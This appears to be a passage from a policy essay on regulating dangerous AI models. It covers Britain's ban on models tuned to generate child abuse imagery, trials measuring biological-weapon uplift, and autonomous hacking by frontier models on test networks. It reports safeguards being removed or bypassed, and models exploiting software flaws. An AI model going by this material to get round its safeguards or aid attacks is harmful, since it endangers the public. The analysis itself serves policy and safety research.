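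Two democracies therefore disagree about whether to ban possession of a file that has no direct victim. A general-purpose model has no direct victim either, so the case for banning it rests on what somebody might do with it later.

### How police and companies find the files

Most online services look for CSAM by comparing uploads with images that investigators have already identified. Software reduces each known image to a short string of digits called a hash, and the service compares the hash of each upload with a list of these, so nobody has to look at the pictures again.

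An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so services also use fuzzy hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or resizes a picture slightly. Meta's PDQ system, for example, turns an image into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these, and Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match.

The method is fast and reveals little else about a person's files. Checking a phone against the millions of known files in Britain's police database takes about 15 seconds. The 2026 Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains CSAM. In trials with consenting travellers, 70% of the 44 devices officers examined yielded useful intelligence, according to the Home Office's factsheet. IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* (2026) reported in November that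 new British rules will also make pornography sites use hash matching to detect known CSAM.

American police also rely on matching. In July 2026 another appeals court held in *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (2026) that a company's automated match can count as a private search, so the police in that case could open the file without violating the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

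Matching can only find copies of images that someone has already found. The Home Office concedes that its scan will miss newly made material. This was a smaller problem when most of the images in circulation were old. In the Stanford discussion, the technologist David Thiel explains that companies built their defences on the assumption that most images would be old, and that generative models made that assumption false by producing thousands of new images a day. A new AI image is not in the database, and its hash will usually not be close to any known hash.

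Matching would be even less useful against model weights. A site such as Hugging Face could use exact hashes to block unaltered copies of a model that a court had banned, but a little further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. A fuzzier comparison might show that a file was made from a known model, but it wouldn't show that the file is illegal, because thousands of harmless versions may have been made from the same one. Investigators would need other evidence, such as what the seller advertised, or would have to run the model and see what it produces.

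### What section 72 prohibits

British law already banned AI-generated CSAM, but not the models that offenders had tuned to make it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, discovered an anonymous webpage linking to models tuned to the likenesses of 128 named victims. These models seem close to the images in *Ferber* because they exploit particular children and have no lawful purpose.

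Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes such models illegal in England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 do the same in Northern Ireland and Scotland. It is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" CSAM. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the holder ever generated an image.

The definition of "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. It therefore seems to cover a file of weights, a small add-on that changes how another model behaves, and a website that generates images on request.

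The phrase "made or adapted for use" resembles the wording of Britain's Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for use in injuring people, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A knuckleduster is made for injury, a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it, and a kitchen knife counts only if the person carrying it means to hurt someone. Section 72 has no equivalent of the kitchen-knife category. On its wording, someone who has an ordinary image model and plans to misuse it does not possess a banned generator, though generating an illegal image with it would be a crime. The Home Office accordingly promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

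The Act provides several defences, which the accused has to prove. They protect a person who:

- received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time
- did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was
- was preventing, detecting or investigating crime
- was working for an intelligence agency or for Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety role.

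Internet companies that only transmit data are exempt. A site that hosts a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. If a company commits the offence, directors who consented to or connived at it are guilty too. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as for possessing an indecent photograph of a child.

Section 72 may not be in force yet. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only certain provisions started on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under section 255, section 72 starts only on a day that a minister sets by regulations, and the official text still marked it as not in force in late August. We therefore have no record yet of how courts interpret it or whether it deters anyone.

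The Act also extends an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guides for creating AI-generated CSAM. Parliament has now banned AI-generated CSAM, the weights of models tuned to produce it, and written instructions for producing it. But it has not restricted the general research on image generation that made all of this possible.

### Letting people test the models

The possession ban also made it harder to make models safe. Developers could not test whether a new image model could produce CSAM, because a successful test would have been a crime. According to AISI, most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead.

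In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Ministers would authorise selected AI developers and charities, including the IWF, to test models under strict conditions. Experts would help design rules to stop illegal material from leaking and to protect researchers' wellbeing. Under the 2026 Act, ministers can also allow organisations to possess banned generators for testing.

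Nuclear law has a similar exception for licensed laboratories, and any ban on weapons-capable AI models would need one too. Without it, the law would stop safety researchers from studying the models while people who ignored the law kept working with them.

Testing has limits even when it is legal. AISI warns that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models, which users can fine-tune afterwards. AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn have therefore published a protocol for the sites that host models as well as the companies that develop them.

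### Bans on "nudification" apps

The European Union has banned a related kind of tool, "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated CSAM, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is part of the EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates those who put AI systems on the market or use them professionally. The ban does not make it a crime for a private person to keep a file of weights, so it is milder than section 72.

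Britain has its own law on these tools. The law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* covers the changes in the 2026 Act. In October 2026, the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, whose title suggests that the offences concern making or supplying the tools.

### How much AI-generated material there is

The most widely quoted figures come from the IWF, and some are easy to misread. In November 2025 the government announced that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled, from 199 in January to October 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a webpage, which may contain one image or hundreds. According to the notes to the same announcement, the number of individual AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The share in the most severe legal category rose from 41% to 56%.

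The IWF also identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, which the Home Office describes as an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large because the previous year's total was only 13.

The latest figures are clearer evidence of growth. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

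These figures count what the IWF's analysts found and confirmed, not how much exists. The analysts once found 3,512 AI images in a month on a single dark-web forum, so a year's total can depend heavily on where they look. The figures also leave out images that someone makes and never shares. AI material is still a small part of what the charity finds. In 2025 it confirmed 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds. It confirmed 426 AI reports in ten months, well under 1% of that total.

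### When the maker of a general model is liable

Section 72 leaves open whether a developer is criminally liable when someone else misuses its ordinary image model. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, examined this question under German law. They imagined a case in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and generates CSAM with it, then changed one detail at a time, such as the safeguards or how the developer published the model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed the cases in separate groups, then resolved their differences.

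They concluded that the user is the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the person responsible would be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, not the company itself. A conviction requires intent, not just carelessness, but intent can include recognising the risk of misuse and accepting it.

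A charge of aiding is unlikely to succeed if the developer used the best available safeguards and reduced the risk to a level the law tolerates. Weak or missing safeguards may suggest that the developer accepted the risk. Forbidding CSAM in the terms of use doesn't protect a developer, and may help the prosecution by showing that the developer saw the danger. A stated purpose that includes nudity can also count as evidence of intent.

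Safeguards have to be up to date when the user downloads the model or, if the developer runs it as a service, at every request. This seems to give developers a bad incentive, because a company that publishes weights and never looks at them again has fewer chances to learn of misuse, and so fewer duties to act, than one that keeps control of its model. It's also unclear how much credit a developer should get for safeguards that users can remove.

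If a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. These are experts' readings of German law, not court rulings. But they show that a country can hold model makers responsible for serious negligence-like conduct only if prosecutors can prove that the makers knowingly accepted the danger.

### A purpose-built model and a general one

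If an offender fine-tunes a general image model that illustrators and advertisers use so that it makes CSAM, the new model might be the same size as the original and have very similar weights, but the law treats the two very differently.

| | Purpose-built model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses | None, apart from authorised testing | Illustration, advertising, design and much else |
| Is possession a crime under section 72? | Yes, once it is in force | No |
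| The maker's liability in Germany, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Intent to help offenders is clear | Depends largely on safeguards and on what the maker knew and accepted |
| What the public loses from a ban | Almost nothing | A widely used tool |

This is a sensible place to draw the line for image models, although offenders can still obtain the general model and adapt it in private. Banning the general model would take a useful tool away from a great many people to stop a small minority.

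The same line would do little about the danger people see in frontier models. A law modelled on section 72 could ban a language model that somebody had fine-tuned to help design biological weapons, but many people worry that a general model could already give such help once a user has removed its safeguards. The thousands of altered text models that Casper and colleagues counted would probably not count as "adapted for use" in making weapons under the British wording, since people remove refusals for many reasons and an altered model will answer ordinary questions, such as those about tax, as readily as questions about toxins.

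A stricter law could ban any model capable of giving serious help with a weapon, whatever its purpose. That would cover general-purpose models, but it would drop the purpose limit that lets section 72 avoid restricting much legitimate use. It would also be hard to obey. People can usually recognise CSAM, but someone who downloads a model to write software has no easy way to know whether it could help a chemist make a nerve agent. A fair possession offence would need a public list of banned models, which officials would have to update as new versions came out.

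### What carries over to dangerous models

Governments banned CSAM outright because each image harmed a child and the images had almost no lawful value. They did not wait for mass deaths. A government could likewise ban a dangerous file without first showing that it might kill a million people, which answers one common objection to strict AI rules.

Copies of CSAM survive despite the ban, as the IWF's 311,610 reports show, but few people would repeal it for that reason. The ban keeps the material off legitimate sites and lets police arrest people for having it, without proving that they have done anything worse. This also weakens the objection that a ban on model weights would be pointless because copies would survive.

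How much evasion a society can tolerate, however, depends on what the remaining copies can do. If a ban had prevented 99% of the roughly 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, about 30,000 a month would have remained. A 99% reduction would be an enormous success against CSAM, but it might not be enough for a model that could help one group kill thousands of people. Someone planning a massacre is also unlikely to be deterred by a five-year sentence for possession.

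A ban on release would probably be more effective than a ban on possession. Companies publish open weights under their own names and have assets, staff and customers to lose, so most would obey the law where they operate. A possession offence would mainly add a way to punish people who keep or pass on copies. Neither ban would bind a developer in a country that refused to cooperate, and governments agree much less about dangerous AI models than about CSAM.

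The reasons in *Ferber* and *Osborne* don't transfer well to general models. Copying the weights of such a model doesn't harm anyone until someone misuses them, and most of the demand comes from people with lawful purposes. The argument for banning the model is that it makes a later crime more likely. A similar argument failed in *Ashcroft*, although a biological attack could do vastly more harm. Whether weights count as speech is a separate question.

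British terrorism law may be a closer precedent than CSAM law. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A reasonable excuse, such as journalism or research, is a defence. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the offence does not cover information in everyday use merely because a terrorist could also use it. A similar law for AI could cover a model fine-tuned on weapons data but would probably leave a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3 legal.

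## Evidence on biological weapons

A ban on models that could give serious help with a weapon makes sense only if some models can give it. Researchers have studied this most closely for biological weapons. People compare this misuse with nuclear weapons more often than any other because a deliberate epidemic could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, or far more. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with other tools, such as web search. If 10% of people succeed with web search and 20% with a model, the uplift is twofold. A twofold uplift matters much less if it raises the chance of success from one in a billion to two in a billion.

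### How researchers measure uplift

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, so every study measures a substitute.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Put the same questions to models and to human experts | Answering a question is easier than doing an experiment |
| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to extract dangerous help from a model and judge how good it is | The result rests on a few people's opinions, usually with no comparison group |
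| Trials on written plans | Have some people write a plan with a model and others with web search alone, then grade the plans | A plan that reads well can fail in a laboratory |
| Randomised laboratory trials | Make the same comparison with real laboratory work on harmless materials | Trials are slow and expensive, so samples are small and the models are old by the time results appear |

Models have looked most dangerous in the knowledge tests and least dangerous in the laboratory.

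### Knowledge tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems such as why an experiment went wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report on one of the models tested, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of the questions need images. In the usual format, the person or model must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. A guess on a list of ten is right about once in 1,000 tries, so even experts score badly, getting 21.1% on the questions without images.

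In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on the full test, roughly twice the experts' average. It outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a similar result on the institute's private questions about failed experiments. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher.

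These results are impressive, but they measure the quality of the advice rather than what a beginner could do with it. Specialists wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong.

### Trials on written plans

The first trials found that language models gave little help with biological weapons. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in which 12 teams of three people planned a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The models made no statistically significant difference, and none of the plans was viable. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers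 by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, too little to rule out chance. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, though people still cite them as evidence that AI adds nothing to web search.

Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans written with Claude averaged 63%, and those written without it averaged 25%. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper on open-weight models, cites this result as a 2.53-fold uplift.

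That figure helped to trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 concluded that the company could not rule out the degree of uplift that its policy links to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections, which include filters that screen conversations for help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

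The 2.53 figure compares marks on a grading scheme, so it doesn't mean that someone with Claude was 2.53 times as likely to end up with a weapon. In groups this small, one or two unusually good participants can shift the average a lot. But Anthropic did run a trial and publish the result. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

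The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar when it asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible version were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for those with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the model group did.

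In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts took, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. Ten people did most of the written tests, so the result may not hold for novices in general. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them, which suggests that the novices could have used the models more effectively.

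### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them web search alone and the other half web search plus the leading models with their safety filters off. Participants received training only in safety. Their tasks used harmless materials and resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

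Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This surprised almost everyone who had tried to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate.

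However, nine successes are too few to rule out that models help. The results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measurements from the trial point to modest help. In the model group, 69% of people succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group than in the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.42-fold uplift, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

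One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily write down. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. They went back to the participants' chat logs and notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right ingredients, of whom 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right ingredients and method in their last attempt. So the success rate among people with a workable plan was about 41%, not 21%.

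This matters because better models can correct bad advice more easily than poor laboratory technique. The reanalysis, by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle vague questions better. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, but I would not expect a trial with current models to have the same result.

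No published trial of that size appears to have tested the 2026 models. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more did better. It gives no figures for this, and Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success.

### From advice to a weapon

Someone who wants to kill many people with a disease needs materials, laboratory skill, a way to check that the product works and a way to deliver it. Good advice helps with some of these much more than others.

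The 2025 trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test how hard it would be to set one up. Existing controls may be weaker than people assume. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, that held thousands of vials of biological material, some of it possibly dangerous. Police and the FBI didn't raid a connected site in Las Vegas until January 2026, three years after the first discovery. The case shows that a private laboratory can escape notice for years, though not that anyone there was making a weapon.

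Specialists disagree most about laboratory skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. They say beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. In the laboratory trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which is some evidence against this view. But a determined group could take longer and recruit a biology graduate.

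Models may help experts more than beginners. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software by themselves, which lets a specialist try far more designs. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written tasks with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Graders still judged none of their plans fully viable.

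Testing and delivery remain the least studied steps. An attacker could use a model for ideas on how to solve a problem, but would still have to test a particular batch to learn whether it works. State weapons programmes needed years of trials to find out, and the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

### What developers conclude about their newest models

Anthropic now goes further than it did in 2025 and judges that its strongest models do provide serious uplift. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

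- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons.

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". In June, it called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

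These judgements warrant caution because the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included a revised threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Some critics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products look powerful.

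But the warnings cost Anthropic business, and a company that only wanted publicity would have had cheaper ways to get it. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, including harmless ones, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. In August it cut the number of blocks by about 85% while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

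CB-1 is also consistent with the laboratory trial. A model can meaningfully help people who still mostly fail, and the trial tested models a year older.

### The record of attacks

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have killed few people with them. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but failed because it used the wrong strain and made a weak preparation. Two years later it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. In 1984, followers of Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

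*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* argues that Aum had the motive and money and lacked only expertise, which AI now supplies. Aum's choice of strain supports this, since a knowledgeable adviser might have caught the mistake. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, also support it. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had the expertise and access that Aum lacked.

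Aum's members included trained scientists, and they still failed to make effective biological weapons. Many thousands of people already have the relevant skills, and almost none of them attack anyone. Most terrorists choose guns and explosives, which are easier to get and more predictable. So a lack of expertise probably explains some of the rarity of biological attacks, and a lack of interest explains much of the rest. AI could give more people the expertise without making them more interested, but even a few additional capable attackers would matter if one of them could start a pandemic.

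In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The five cases the company described are some evidence about who might misuse models in this way. They involved trained researchers rather than the novices in most uplift studies. But work that could support a weapon isn't proof that anyone intended to build one.

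### Comparison with a nuclear detonation

The worst biological attack could kill far more people than one nuclear bomb. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 70 times the highest estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined, and another pathogen could be just as contagious and more lethal. A full nuclear war could be worse still. But most biological agents don't spread from person to person, and an attack with one of those would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb in a city.

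Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance over ten years is about 3%, and at 0.7% it is about 7%. These figures include laboratory accidents. The forecasters disagreed widely, with a quarter initially putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

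In a 2024 survey by the same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.25% a year. The yearly figures are similar, but the nuclear question used a much higher death threshold. By these estimates, nuclear weapons are still the greater danger, though AI might narrow the gap.

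Defences against nuclear and biological weapons also differ. Nothing protects a city once a bomb explodes in it, so governments rely on controlling the material and threatening retaliation. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, which leaves time for masks, isolation, treatments and perhaps vaccines. But investigators may never identify the attacker, which weakens the threat of retaliation. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, whereas governments mostly have to deter a state programme.

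One of the more promising defences is screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening makes an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker used, and it inconveniences far fewer people than a ban on frontier models would. Like hash matching for CSAM, it works best on items already on a list, and it needs nearly every supplier to take part. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in American DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Closing those gaps seems worthwhile whatever governments decide about AI.

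### Why open weights matter most

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The public gets a safer product only because Anthropic keeps the weights and decides which safeguards run with them.

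Safeguards on closed models are far from perfect. The UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic also mistakenly left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, August 2026).

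Still, safeguards on closed models can improve. The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to get past one system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The developer of a closed model can also fix a weakness for every user at once and ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the five groups of scientists, but neither remedy works for models with open weights.

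Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and if Anthropic is right about CB-1, an open-weight model of similar ability would give the same help to anyone with suitable hardware. This is a much stronger argument for restricting the release of such weights than for banning the closed models. Not everyone who downloaded the weights could make a weapon, since they would still need the materials and the skill.

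The UK AI Security Institute cites early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of a model's training data can keep it from acquiring dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones. If this proves reliable, companies could publish the weights of capable models that would be of little use to an attacker. It is not yet clear how precise the method is, and a model that knows less virology would also be less useful to people developing vaccines.

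## Evidence on cyberattacks

The clearest dangerous ability that current AI models have shown is computer hacking. Hacking is easier to study than biological weapons, because researchers can build a network of computers, tell a model to break into it and count how often it succeeds.

A serious attack has three main stages. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets someone do what the developers meant to prevent. The attacker then writes an exploit, code that uses the mistake to steal data or take control. Finally, the attacker moves from one computer to another, sometimes for weeks, until reaching something valuable. In 2026, several models carried out all three stages in tests without human help.

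### Claude Mythos and its restricted release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system.

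The company worried more about what the model could do with the flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic tests that use real flaws that developers have already fixed. One of them, ExploitBench, has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos wrote exploits that took full control of V8 for 21 of these flaws, and no other model did so for any of them with the same test software. One of Mythos's exploits followed a plan that a creator of the test had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

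The second test, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws and gives the model two hours for each. Mythos exploited 157, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from two months earlier, exploited 15. The models attacked real programs in a test setting. The researchers told them where each flaw was and, in ExploitGym's basic setup, switched off some standard defences.

Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similar restricted release. Anthropic later released the safeguarded Fable models to the public but kept Mythos restricted. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

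Some experts thought the alarm was marketing. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic would not release details. He may be partly right about finding flaws, since Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of them. There is stronger evidence that Mythos was ahead at writing exploits and carrying out long attacks, some of it from a government tester.

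### Attacks on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its narrower tests, a model has to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

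A real intrusion can take dozens of steps, so AISI also builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

| Range | What the model attacks | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended network with a planted route of 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of it finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. |
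| Cooling Tower | A network that includes the technology for running industrial equipment | The first version of Mythos Preview failed. The later one finished 3 of 10 attempts. |
| Zero Energy | A better-defended network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, emphasises that the models found routes that nobody had built into the range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models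 ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public could do with the released version. The network had automated defences, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most company networks, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show how much more a model could do.

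The result should most worry the many organisations that have no one watching their networks at night. It is much weaker evidence about the risk to a bank with a round-the-clock security team. AISI still thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's scale. One criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

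Models' cyber abilities have improved very quickly. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested models alongside ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months.

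The exact rate is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six in every attempt, so by May the test was almost too easy to measure what the best models could do.

### Flaws in real software

Models have also found many flaws in widely used software. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Mozilla later fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

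That second figure comes from the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which counted over 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found. The update also describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Mythos reported 6,202 flaws in these projects that it rated high or critical. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be real and serious.

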